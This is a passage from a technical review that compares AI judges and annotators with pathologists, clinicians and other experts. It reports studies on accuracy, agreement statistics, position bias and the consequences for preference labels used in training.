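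GPT-5 was far behind PathChat+ when it had to name the diagnosis itself, but all three models scored between 74% and 78% on the multiple-choice questions, with no significant difference between them. A multiple-choice question supplies the candidate answers, as a preference pair does. GPT-5 may be able to recognise a correct answer that it would not have produced, which would make it more useful as an annotator. The questions also covered treatment, prognosis and suitable tests, so general medical knowledge may have helped. The wording of the options may also have given some of the answers away. *DALPHIN* did not test the models without the images, so it can't separate these explanations.

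### Plausible answers without the image

In *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on five public sets of pathology questions, once with the images and once without. Random guessing would score 32.2% on average. Google's Gemini-3-Pro scored 76.0% with the images and 53.5% without them, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 68.1% and 46.9%. Nearly half of Gemini's advantage over guessing, and about two fifths of GPT-5.4's, therefore did not require the images.

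A model can do this because the text of a question contains clues to the answer. The question may mention an organ in which one of the listed diseases is much more common than the others, or only one option may fit the way pathologists usually write. In one example, a specialised model called Patho-R1 chose the same correct option whether it received the right image, an unrelated image, a blank image or no image.

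A preference label would not reveal such guessing. Suppose developers collect 100 pairs of answers about skin lesions, and one answer in each pair diagnoses basal cell carcinoma and the other trichoepithelioma. In 90 cases the lesion is a carcinoma, the more common tumour. An annotator that ignores the images and always prefers the more common diagnosis will agree with pathologists on 90 pairs, so it will look like a good annotator. But it will mislabel every trichoepithelioma, and a policy trained on its labels would learn never to make that diagnosis. Such an annotator fails when the disease is not the one the text would suggest, which is when the image matters most.

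Plausibility may be even less useful for comparing two answers from the same policy. A trained policy seldom writes an answer that sounds absurd, whereas the wrong options in a multiple-choice test can be clumsy. If both answers sound equally likely, an annotator that does not use the image can compare them only by length, detail and tone.

Zhang and colleagues tried to build a test that depends more on the image. They started with 13,139 public questions and discarded those that two leading commercial models both answered correctly from the text alone, then those that at least three of five other models could answer the same way. Two pathologists reviewed the remaining 6,356 questions, with a senior colleague to settle disagreements, and kept 1,500. The researchers added 600 questions, written with help from GPT-5.4, about images from a private teaching atlas. On the combined set, where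 guessing would score 25%, Gemini-3-Pro scored 76.5% with the images and 54.2% without. GPT-5.4 scored 74.1% and 50.0%.

The scores without images stayed surprisingly high after this filtering. On the 1,500 filtered questions, GPT-5.4 averaged 49.8% without images and Gemini 55.1%. These add up to more than 100%, so at least 4.9% of the questions must have been answered correctly by both models from the text alone. The filter should have removed such questions, since it apparently used the same two models. Most likely, the models make informed guesses that vary from one attempt to the next, so they can correctly answer questions they got wrong during filtering.

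The same results also show that these models get diagnostic information from images. On the atlas questions that required diagnostic reasoning, Gemini rose from 36.7% without the image to 79.2% with it, and GPT-5.4 from 30.8% to 70.0%. There were only about 120 such questions, and teaching atlases tend to show clear examples. But gains of around 40 percentage points are hard to explain unless the models can recognise a good deal of pathology in a clear image. It remains unclear how often a model used as an annotator relies on the image when the text already suggests an answer.

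Replacing the general-purpose annotator with one trained on pathology may not solve the problem. Patho-R1's developers built it from a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On the five public sets, its average score was 8.4 points higher than Qwen's with images and 9.4 points higher without them. Much of what the extra training added was therefore probably knowledge of how pathology questions and answers go together. On the filtered questions, two of four specialised models gained more from the images than the general-purpose models they came from, and the other two gained less.

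Zhang and colleagues also measured which parts of an image received attention when ten open-weight models processed the name of a structure, such as a tumour nest. In the smaller set of models they examined most closely, attention was spread almost evenly over the image and changed little when they substituted the name of a different structure. This is weaker evidence than the scores without images, because attention weights only indirectly indicate what a model uses. But it suggests that a model can name the right structure without having located it.

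### From clean tiles to whole slides

Some work in a pathology laboratory requires good eyesight but little medical knowledge, and general-purpose models can do it well. Before software can analyse a scanned slide, it has to separate the tissue from the empty glass. Jain, Buzzanca and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models as Zero-Annotation Oracles in Histopathology*, gave this task to Qwen3-VL, an open general-purpose model, in a version with 8 billion parameters. They used 75 slides of kidney transplants in three stains and measured the overlap between the area the model marked, $A$, and the area people had marked, $B$, with the Dice coefficient:

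$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

A score of 1 means the two areas coincide. Qwen scored between 0.84 and 0.86 on every stain without training examples. GrandQC, a program built for the purpose, scored slightly higher on H&E, at 0.87, but only about 0.77 on the two less common stains. Jain and colleagues argue that telling tissue from glass is ordinary image recognition, which depends on colour and texture rather than histopathology. The scores support their argument, since GrandQC lost its advantage on stains that were rare in its training data.

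Qwen was also good at spotting out-of-focus images. On 200 image patches, it agreed with a human consensus with a kappa of 0.989, though weighted kappa fell to 0.708 when an intermediate grade, "mild blur", was included. In another test, a Gemini model graded tissue outlines that researchers had deliberately damaged by known amounts, so each outline had a known correct grade. The model gave that grade 70.8% of the time, compared with 64.6% for people.

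Jain and colleagues then trained a small network only on Qwen's labels of tissue and background, and it matched Qwen on new slides while running about 100 times faster. These labels record what a patch contains and are not preference labels, but they show that an AI annotator can supply useful training data in pathology when the task does not need a pathologist's knowledge. On 32 difficult slides, chosen because dirt and stray stain resembled tissue, Qwen's Dice score was 0.77, and it rose to 0.85 after the researchers' system gave Qwen labelled examples from the same slide.

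Newer models can also recognise some signs of disease in a small picture. Ge and Qiu tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's gpt-6-sol on breast cancer slide tiles, some of which contained necrosis, or dead tissue. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen necrotic tile a higher score than a randomly chosen tile without necrosis. Opus had an AUROC of 0.97 and gpt-6-sol 0.91, where guessing would give 0.5.

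Whole slides were much harder. Ge and Qiu took 29 breast cancer slides and asked 189 questions of the kind a pathologist answers in a standard report, such as what grade the tumour is or whether it has entered small vessels. Four leading models, given a thumbnail of the slide and six tiles, answered 58% to 66% correctly. Always giving the most common answer to each type of question would have scored 67%. Two models that chose their own views of the slide did no better, at 59% and 61%. Written descriptions of the slide did not help either.

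Opus could pick out necrotic tiles almost perfectly, but when asked whether a slide contained necrosis, on a larger set covering many cancers, it was right only 55.8% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have been right 66% of the time, and a classifier trained for this question 83% of the time. A sample of six tiles out of 14,000 can easily miss a small necrotic area. The reference answers also set some limit on any model's score, because they came from written reports, which may describe tissue that is not on the slide.

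Results on other questions were mixed. Opus picked the correct cancer type from 32 options on 65.9% of slides, compared with 93.3% for a trained classifier and 12% for always guessing the most common type. It matched a trained classifier at judging how actively the tumour cells were dividing. But it was poor at judging the size of cell nuclei, even in a small picture that showed them clearly. It chose the right size class 43% of the time, compared with 35% for always guessing the most common class and 83% for Ge and Qiu's system. Some basic visual measurements therefore remain difficult for a late-2026 model, and a small field of view is not the only obstacle.

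When the four leading models could query Ge and Qiu's specialised system, which had processed the whole slide, their scores on the 189 questions rose to between 78% and 79%. Ge and Qiu had an interest in the success of the system, which they built, and the test used only 29 slides. Still, the improvement suggests that the general-purpose models could combine pathology findings once they had them, and that extracting them from the slide was harder. An annotator comparing two answers about a whole slide would face the same difficulty. If it never receives the tile with the decisive evidence, it can't determine which answer is right, even with enough knowledge and careful instructions.

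### How models grade wrong answers

These diagnostic tests show what models can answer, but a judge must assess an answer that somebody else has written. *PathOPEN* (Naeem, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with pathologists on this task. Two pathologists wrote questions about 157 cases, along with correct answers and deliberately wrong ones. A wrong answer might contain a subtle factual error or describe a different disease. Five other pathologists then rated how close each wrong answer came to being right, both in its reasoning and in its use of the image. They gave 2 for a near miss, 1 for a moderate miss and 0 for a far miss.

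The judges were two open-weight general-purpose models, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B. They received the same rubric as the pathologists, along with the image, the question and the wrong answer. Naeem and colleagues calculated weighted kappa for each judge, criterion and group of answers. The average was 0.142 for Qwen and 0.114 for InternVL, and none of the 24 values reached 0.26. Both judges did worse on wrong answers to open questions than on wrong options from multiple-choice questions. On the open questions, kappa averaged 0.104 for Qwen and 0.054 for InternVL. Answers to open questions are also closer to what a policy writes during training.

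Both judges were more lenient than the pathologists. These are the shares of ratings for closeness of reasoning:

| | Near miss | Moderate miss | Far miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologists | 14.6% | 34.9% | 50.5% |
| Qwen | 35.5% | 24.1% | 40.4% |
| InternVL | 43.2% | 42.6% | 14.2% |

InternVL gave the same rating as the pathologist on 33% of answers and Qwen on 41%. Rating every answer a far miss would have matched the pathologists about half the time. InternVL rated 58% of answers as closer to correct than the pathologist did, and 9% as further from correct. It gave a near-miss rating to 35% of the answers that pathologists rated as far misses.

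These figures can be turned into a rough estimate of what would happen if developers used such scores to make preference labels. Both answers in a training pair are often wrong on a hard case, so the annotator has to pick the less wrong one. Suppose it scores two wrong answers separately, and the one with the higher score becomes the preferred answer. If the judges' scores for the two answers are independent, their published rates give the following results:

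| | Prefers the better answer | Prefers the worse answer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, near miss against moderate miss | 29% | 27% | 44% |
| Qwen, near miss against moderate miss | 31% | 33% | 36% |
| InternVL, near miss against far miss | 43% | 20% | 37% |
| Qwen, near miss against far miss | 46% | 21% | 33% |

On this estimate, the judges could not distinguish near misses from moderate misses. They did better when the other answer was a far miss, but about a fifth of the labels would still favour it. A judge given both answers to a question side by side might do better.

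Only one pathologist rated each answer, so how well two pathologists would have agreed is unknown. Some of the low kappa may come from the pathologists' own inconsistency, which can be considerable when experts rate text. Inconsistency alone is unlikely to explain why InternVL used "near miss" three times as often as the pathologists did, although a different reading of the rubric might. When six smaller models answered the multiple-choice questions, five chose near misses more often than far misses, which gives the pathologists' ratings some support. Two further checks of this kind found no consistent pattern.

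The rubric also measured only how close an answer came to the truth, so a near miss could still harm the patient. For example, calling a basal cell carcinoma a trichoepithelioma could count as a near miss because the two tumours look alike, but it could leave a cancer untreated. Every answer in this comparison was wrong, so the ratings can't be used to estimate how often the judges would rate a wrong answer above a right one. Larger commercial models read images better and may also grade better.

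Qwen gave the same score as the pathologist much more often, 95.2% of the time, when it rated whether yes-or-no questions required evidence from the image. But about 97% of the ratings were in one category, and kappa was −0.022, which means the agreement was no better than chance.

A second AI judge was not a dependable check on the first. Naeem and colleagues had InternVL and Qwen rate the multiple-choice options from *PathOPEN* and two other pathology question sets, this time without pathologists. InternVL ranked *PathOPEN* first for how plausible the wrong options were and how closely they related to the image, while Qwen ranked it last.

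## Clinical text: agreement between AI judges and clinicians

For clinical text, developers can put the patient's record, the answer and even the relevant guideline into an AI judge's prompt, so the judge doesn't have to find the evidence in an image. Its agreement with clinicians still varies a great deal between tasks.

### A narrow question with the guidelines supplied

One of the best results comes from the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, where 112 surgical patients exchanged 1,285 messages with a virtual assistant in 2026. The assistant uses approved educational material to answer questions about preparing for and recovering from surgery. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026), two physicians independently sorted the exchanges into four classes, based on whether the message was within the assistant's scope and whether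 the assistant handled it properly. They then discussed their disagreements, with a third physician if necessary. A judge running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the same class as the physicians 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852.

The physicians considered 928 of the assistant's responses correct and 357 incorrect. The judge accepted 94.6% of the correct ones and rejected 90.2% of the incorrect ones. Developers could use such verdicts to label pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. If the judge's errors on the two answers are independent, it would accept only the correct answer in 85% of pairs and only the incorrect one in 0.5%. It would give both answers the same verdict in the remaining 14%, which the developers could discard. A judge that had to choose between the two answers would label the doubtful pairs too.

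Several conditions favoured this judge. Its prompt set out the physicians' criteria as a decision tree, with worked examples, rules for borderline cases and excerpts from approved guidelines. Collaco and colleagues had refined the prompt beforehand on 132 invented questions. They also counted a response as incorrect if the assistant had no answer to a question within its scope. A missing answer is easier to recognise than a subtle medical error, so the judge may catch fewer than 90% of subtle errors. The judge and the assistant both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a model may overlook errors that come from gaps in its own knowledge. The guideline excerpts may have reduced this problem by giving the judge facts to check answers against.

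### What the reviews found

Two reviews suggest that good agreement is fairly common. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 134 studies. In the 13 compared on percentage agreement with experts, agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. In ten studies that reported kappa, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. The choice of reference standard had a large effect in one study, where a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%.

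*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) sorted 49 studies by type of task. Agreement was 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation, 0.64 to 0.79 for semi-structured assessments and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. These values aren't all on the same scale, because the lowest for complex reasoning appears to be an intraclass correlation and the highest an F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy. In the two benchmarks that seem to have supplied those two values, physicians agreed with each other about as little as they agreed with the AI judges, so much of the low agreement must come from the tasks themselves.

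The evidence behind these ranges is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Of the 49 studies, 13 involved no human experts, and the others used a median of three. Only three studies tested whether the order of the answers affected the verdict. Only seven compared answers in pairs, so most of the evidence concerns judges that score one text at a time.

### Six judges on German hospital documents

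Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested pointwise, pairwise and pass-or-fail judgements on documents from University Hospital Essen. Clinicians had already rated all the texts in earlier studies:

| Format | Texts | Clinicians | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Three or four per summary | A score from 1 to 5 on seven criteria |
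| Pointwise | 97 summaries of nursing records | At least four per summary | A score from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, yes or no on two |
| Pairwise | 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a person and one by a model | Four per pair | Left, right or equal on five criteria |
| Pass-or-fail | 710 sections of letters explaining tumour board results to patients | Two oncologists | Whether the section contains a major or critical error |

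For the letters, a section counted as faulty if either oncologist found a serious error in it, because missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm.

The judges were six open-weight models with 24 to 235 billion parameters: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, Mistral's Magistral, and MedGemma, which Google had trained further on medical material. Pakull and colleagues tried four set-ups: a prompt with only the criteria as the clinicians had seen them, one that included definitions from the clinicians' training codebook, one that included example judgements, and a vote among three of the models.

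The table below compares the judges' agreement with the clinicians to the clinicians' agreement with each other. The figures are AC2 for scores and AC1 for the other two formats.

| | Clinicians with each other | Judges with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Report summaries, scores | 0.96 | 0.62–0.87 |
| Nursing summaries, scores | 0.80 | 0.69–0.86 |
| Patient letters, errors | 0.89 | 0.52–0.88 |
| Discharge summaries, pairs | 0.78 | 0.20–0.50 |

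The judges did worst on pairs. The clinicians agreed with each other about as well on the discharge summaries as on the nursing summaries, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the drop.

No prompt improved all three formats for any model, and voting brought no measurable gain. Pakull and colleagues had expected detailed codebook definitions to help, but the definitions increased every model's average scoring error. They suggest that the definitions displaced the meanings the models had already learned for words such as "accurate", but they did not test this. Example judgements improved pairwise accuracy for all six models, by 14.2 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b. On the patient letters, the same kind of prompt raised the share of errors found by one Qwen model by 16.7 points and lowered it for another by 14.8 points.

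### What changes when a judge replaces the clinicians

Pakull and colleagues then chose one well-aligned judge for each format and counted how many decisions would change if it replaced the clinicians. For scores and pairs, they chose gpt-oss-120b with example judgements. It gave a different score on 57.2% of decisions and chose a different winner on 41.7%. For errors in letters, they chose a Qwen3 model with the codebook, and it missed 10.2% of the serious errors. These figures are for the selected judges, not an average of all six.

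The Qwen judge found so many errors partly because it raised many false alarms, and its overall agreement with the oncologists, at 0.52, was the lowest of any combination of model and prompt. Other judges missed far more errors, and MedGemma with the codebook found only 13% of the serious ones, so extra medical training did not ensure that a judge would catch them.

The 57.2% is compatible with AC2 values above 0.8 because, on a five-point scale, AC2 counts a one-step error as only a sixteenth of the largest possible error. Many of the changed scores were also wrong in a consistent direction. On the report summaries, the judge rated conciseness 1.31 points too high on average and accuracy 0.66 points too high. On the nursing summaries, it rated thoroughness 1.05 points too low.

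A constant scoring error does little harm to a preference label. If a judge adds a point to every answer, the better answer still scores higher, unless both reach the top of the scale. An error that changes which answer wins makes the label wrong, so the pairwise result matters most for AI annotators.

The judge disagreed with the clinicians on 41.7% of 175 decisions (five criteria for each of 35 pairs), with a 95% interval of 26.9% to 58.4%. This includes the 8% of decisions that the clinicians called a tie, which the judge never did. Where the clinicians had a clear winner, the judge reversed about 37% of their decisions. It matched them on 58.3% of all decisions, compared with 84.6% for always choosing the human-written summary. On clinical utility, perhaps the criterion closest to what a medical preference label should record, it chose a different winner for 54.3% of pairs. The clinicians'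 agreement with each other on that criterion was only moderate, with an AC1 of about 0.50, but the judges' agreement with them was lower, ranging from 0.09 to 0.42.

All the documents came from one hospital, and 35 pairs is a small sample. Each format used different texts, so the discharge summaries may have been harder to judge in any format. Pakull and colleagues tested no closed frontier models, because European data protection rules restrict sending patient data to outside companies. Their results therefore don't show how well the strongest current models would choose between two clinical texts.

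They also report that the judges' scores differed most from the clinicians' on texts where the clinicians were unanimous, which are the cases with the most reliable reference. This is only weak evidence that judges fail on clear cases, because the measure compares whole distributions of scores and penalises any deviation more heavily when all the clinicians gave the same score. The average scoring error was slightly smaller on the unanimous texts.

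### The order and authorship of the answers

A judge's preference should not depend on which summary comes first, but when Pakull and colleagues reversed the order of each pair, the judges changed between 17% and 34% of their verdicts. MedGemma changed the most, matching the clinicians 54% of the time when the human-written summary came first and 30% when it came second. The order hardly affected gpt-oss-120b's accuracy, which was close to a coin toss at 50% and 48%.

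Developers can show the judge each pair in both orders and average the results, as Lee and colleagues did. This removes the advantage of the first position but does not reveal which answer is better. If a judge chooses whichever summary comes first, the average shows no real preference, and a developer who still forces a label from the two runs records little more than noise.

The judges also seemed to prefer text written by models. Clinicians chose the model's discharge summary in 7.4% of decisions, compared with 33.7% for gpt-oss-120b. The Qwen model that wrote these summaries also served as a judge and might have favoured its own work, but judges from other companies showed the same pattern, some more strongly. Pakull and colleagues conclude that the judges share a preference for surface features of model-written text.

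The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Part of it is that judges switched from the human-written summary to the model's far more often than the reverse when the order changed (32% versus 2% for MedGemma). But a judge that tends to pick whichever summary comes first would produce the same asymmetry, because it would choose the human-written summary when that came first and the model's when the order changed.

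Random errors could also explain why the judge chose the model's text more often than the clinicians did, because the clinicians so rarely chose it. An unbiased judge would choose the model's text 33.7% of the time if it split the clinicians' ties evenly and reversed 29% of their other decisions at random. If the published percentages all describe the same 175 decisions, gpt-oss-120b must have reversed at least seven of the 13 in which the clinicians preferred the model's summary. It reversed only about a third of those in which they preferred the human's. A judge with a strong bias towards model-written text would be expected to reverse a larger share of the decisions that favoured the human's summary than of those that favoured the model's.

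The judges may still have this kind of bias, particularly the smaller ones. Averaged over both orders, MedGemma and Magistral matched the clinicians on about 42% of decisions, slightly below the 46% expected from random choices. Such a bias would do the most damage in training pairs that compare an expert's answer with a model's. When both answers come from the same policy, a judge can't favour one based on authorship, but it could still favour the one with more of the stylistic features it tends to select.

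### Agreement depends on the criterion

A single agreement figure can hide large differences between the qualities a judge assesses. Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, collected 400 questions about eye problems from YouTube comments and had four models answer them. Two open-weight models judged the answers against a reference answer from an ophthalmologist, and a third model decided when they disagreed. A senior ophthalmologist and a resident rated 640 of the same answers, with these kappas:

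| | Judge and ophthalmologist | Judge and resident | Ophthalmologist and resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.788 | 0.745 | 0.664 |
| Empathy | 0.791 | 0.736 | 0.650 |
| Completeness | 0.436 | 0.471 | 0.572 |

The panel of models agreed with each doctor more than the doctors agreed with each other on accuracy and empathy, but less on completeness. The ophthalmologist who rated the answers had also written the reference answers, which probably helped the panel match that doctor's ratings of accuracy. This overlap can't fully explain the result, since the panel also agreed well with the resident.

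Bulla and colleagues defined an accurate answer as one that contains no clinically incorrect information and does not contradict the reference answer. A judge can check this by comparing two texts. A complete answer had to address every medical question in the comment, and a judge may not be able to tell from the reference answer which remarks in a rambling comment count as questions. The two doctors agreed least on completeness, which suggests that its definition left more room for interpretation.

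The sample included many answers that the judge had rated inaccurate, to balance the two classes. This makes kappa more informative, but the sample doesn't show how many errors the judge would catch in ordinary use, where most of the models were accurate at least 95% of the time by the judge's ratings.

Agreement was much lower when physicians and a judge assessed the overall quality of discharge notes. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* (Burn, Zwick and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at a Swiss hospital in which nine physicians rated 150 notes that five model set-ups had written for 30 cases. The physicians scored nine qualities, such as accuracy, organisation and freedom from invented facts. Qwen 2.5 72B, which had written none of the notes, rated them with the same instrument. The researchers then used the ratings to work out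 which set-up's output each rater preferred, much as Sun and colleagues turned scores into preference labels.

Any two physicians preferred the same output 62% to 74% of the time. The judge agreed with individual physicians 46% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. The physicians' inconsistency lowers both ranges, but the agreement formula from the section on measurement can roughly correct for this. If two physicians agree 68% of the time, the middle of their range, and their errors are independent, each is right 80% of the time. A judge that agrees with such a physician 52% of the time, the middle of its range, would then be right on 53% of output pairs.

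This estimate assumes that each pair has a correct answer and that the judge's errors are independent of the physicians'. The judge may instead have applied a consistent standard of its own. In either case, a policy trained on its labels would have learned very little about these physicians' preferences. Qwen 2.5 dates from 2024, and a newer model might do better.

### The same verdict for different reasons

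Patients can't easily notice when an answer is incomplete. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges could recognise medical answers with dangerous omissions. The judges were Llama 3.3 70B, the biomedical model OpenBioLLM-70B, and OpenAI's closed GPT-5 Mini.

One test used 540 model-written answers about prenatal care and the mental health of young adults. Clinicians had marked what each answer omitted and how much harm the omission could do. The AI judges' AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.56, so developers using the scores to choose between a complete answer and an incomplete one would be right at most 56% of the time, barely better than chance. The biomedical model among them did no better than the others.

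AUROC reached 0.66 on 1,281 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The reference verdicts there came less directly from physicians, because GPT-4.1 had applied their criteria to the answers. On both collections, clinicians using a judge to catch 90% of the incomplete answers would still have had to review at least 90% of all answers.

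DeLucia and colleagues also compared the reasons behind the verdicts. When a judge and the clinicians both rated an answer incomplete, their reasons named the same main omission in 24.6% of cases, partly overlapped in 45.2% and were entirely different in 30.2%. For an answer about weightlifting during pregnancy, the clinician's reason was the lack of a warning against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's was the lack of advice on when to stop exercising and of any mention of conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy.

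Both objections may be reasonable, since one answer can omit several important things. The percentages are also approximate, because GPT-5 Mini decided whether the reasons matched, using only a few human-labelled examples as a guide. The disagreements give stronger evidence that judges and clinicians look for different things. When a judge passed an answer that clinicians considered incomplete, its explanation did not mention the clinicians' concern in 49% to 77% of cases, depending on the rubric. When it rejected an answer that clinicians accepted, it cited a non-essential gap in 50% to 81% of cases.

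A judge can choose the correct label for a different reason than a clinician would, but its reasons still matter across many pairs because a policy learns what the winning answers have in common. If a judge regularly rewards general warnings about when to see a doctor, the policy will probably learn to add them. It may not learn to mention the falling weights, even if the labels on the weightlifting questions are right.

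### Which tasks go with high agreement

Judges agreed most with clinicians when they had a narrow question and the material needed to answer it. The Mayo judge had guidelines, and the ophthalmology judge had a reference answer. In a study described in the larger review, a judge checked 13,290 separate statements in accounts of hospital stays and agreed with experts on 89%. Agreement was 73% in a study of mental-health counselling, where the criteria were more subjective. Judges did worst when they had to work out what an answer should have contained, or to choose between two whole documents on qualities such as usefulness.

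Clinicians often agree less with each other on those questions too, but that can't fully explain the AI judges' lower agreement. On discharge notes and discharge summaries, the judges agreed with clinicians much less than the clinicians agreed with each other.

In their review of 134 studies, Li and colleagues attribute high agreement partly to explicit rubrics. Experiments that changed the rubric on the same texts give this explanation only limited support. In the German audit, the codebook definitions increased scoring errors. In the study by DeLucia and colleagues, a more detailed scale raised Llama's AUROC on the HealthBench conversations from 0.53 to 0.65, but GPT-5 Mini's only from 0.64 to 0.66. The more detailed scale made almost no difference on the answers that clinicians had marked directly. Agreement may be high because tasks that suit an explicit rubric are easier to judge.

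Access to evidence is a more plausible explanation, but these studies don't isolate it. Collaco and colleagues reported no version of their judge without the guidelines, and Bulla and colleagues reported none without the reference answers. The effect of the pairwise format is also unknown, because none of these studies had the same judge both score and compare the same clinical texts.

Stronger models may close some of the gap, but they may still be unreliable judges. In one study covered by the larger review, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts and agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.78. Kappa fell to 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts.

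Developers can test a judge on their own task without knowing which of these explanations is right. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) reserved 110 of 300 published cases for physicians' ratings and used those ratings to calibrate a judge on each criterion. The judge then graded 3,040 reports on the other 190 cases. For preference labels, such a test would have to use pairs of answers like those in the training data, because agreement on scores did not carry over to pairs in the German audit.

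## Law, finance, science and other expert fields

Several studies have tested AI judges against dietitians, psychologists, lawyers, financial analysts and research scientists, but in the earliest work spanning several professions, models only sorted texts into categories.

### Sorting professional texts

Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?*, tested language models on six datasets that experts had labelled in finance, biomedicine and law. One task was to decide whether a sentence about monetary policy pointed to tighter or looser policy, and another was to identify the function of a passage in a court's decision. The models received written annotation guidelines along with each text. GPT-4o had the highest average accuracy at 67.8%, compared with 64.9% for Claude 3 Opus and 63.9% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

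GPT-4o's results varied widely around its average. It identified the right type for 82% of contract clauses but the right function for only 44% of court passages, even though it had 32 clause types to choose from and only seven functions. The wording of a clause may often indicate its type, whereas the function of a passage depends on how the court's argument develops.

More computation helped only a little. GPT-4o's average rose to 68.7% when it reasoned step by step, and to 69.6% when its final answer was the most common of five attempts. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the model may lack the necessary knowledge, which would explain the small gains, since repeated attempts can't supply missing facts. They say the models score about a third lower than human experts, but this assumes that the experts' labels are perfect.

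In August 2025, the same team repeated the exercise with newer models in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), using five of the six datasets and 200 texts from each. The models included OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They averaged 72.0% and 72.9% across the five datasets, compared with 68.7% for the best non-reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the court passages, both reasoning models scored 46.5%, no better than Gemini's 47.0%.

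Only two of the 20 comparisons between a reasoning model and the best ordinary result on the same dataset showed a significant improvement. But 200 texts are too few to detect a gain of a few percentage points reliably, so the reasoning models may have been slightly better. Asking the four ordinary models to reason step by step lowered each model's average by 0.4 to 1.7 points.

Discussion among models was more useful. Three models labelled each text, read each other's labels and reasons, and could revise their own for up to two rounds. Accuracy rose on all five datasets and was higher than with a simple vote on the models' first answers. In the 2024 study, discussion had not beaten the best single model. The models nearly always ended in agreement, but many of their labels were still wrong, so agreement is a poor guide to whether a label is correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its first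 label, even when another model had the right one.

Both studies tested classification, in which one label from a fixed list is correct, so the percentages don't measure how well a model would label preferences. Random guessing would be right 14% of the time among seven functions but 50% between two answers, so 44% accuracy on court passages may reflect more skill than 60% on pairs of answers. A model could also mislabel a passage's function and still recognise the better of two legal memos.

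### Choosing between two answers

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer in each pair in their own field, and GPT-4, a model from 2023, judged the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 75% and 72% of the time. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by 4 percentage points in both fields, or one question in 25.

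In explaining their choices, the experts objected to harmful advice, such as an answer that suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4, the judge, often overlooked such faults and justified its choice by repeating details from the answer. It also tended to treat the more detailed answer as the clearer one. Some psychologists preferred a short answer because a long one might overwhelm or worry the client.

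The result was similar in a much larger comparison in science. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where researchers ask questions about the scientific literature and vote for the better of two answers with citations. The first 102 participants had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers. To test AI judges, Zhao and colleagues drew 2,000 votes, 500 from each of four groups of disciplines, excluding ties. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, did best, matching the researchers on 65.1% of pairs. The newer GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, matched them on 63.2%. A second researcher from a closely related field judged 400 of the pairs and agreed with the first on 82%.

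The agreement formula from the section on measurement gives a rough estimate of how often each judge picked the better answer. The estimate assumes, as before, that errors are independent. Here it also assumes that the published rates compare the judge with individual experts.

| | Judge with experts | Experts with each other | Estimated accuracy of one expert | Estimated accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
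| Dietetics, GPT-4 | 64% | 75% | 85% | 70% |
| Mental health, GPT-4 | 60% | 72% | 83% | 65% |
| Scientific literature, o3 | 65% | 82% | 90% | 69% |

By these estimates, an AI annotator would mislabel about a third of the pairs, two to three times as many as a single expert would.

Some of o3's disagreement with the researchers may come from missing evidence. The paper lists the question and the two answers as the judges' input, but not the cited articles. The researchers could look up the citations, and their votes suggest that they cared about them. Answers tended to gain votes when their citations supported the text and lose votes when the citations were irrelevant or contradicted it. A judge without access to the cited articles can't check whether they support the text.

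### A counselling model's training labels

GPT-4o came much closer to expert opinion in a study of panic attacks, where it served as an actual annotator. In *PanicToCalm*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a counselling model by having it talk to GPT-4o, which played a client in the middle of an attack. At each turn, the counselling model wrote ten candidate replies. GPT-4o scored suitable ones from 1 to 5 for empathy and for how directly they guided the client, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies became a training pair. Three experts later judged 50 of the study's preference pairs, shown in random order, and GPT-4o's choice matched the majority's on 88% of them.

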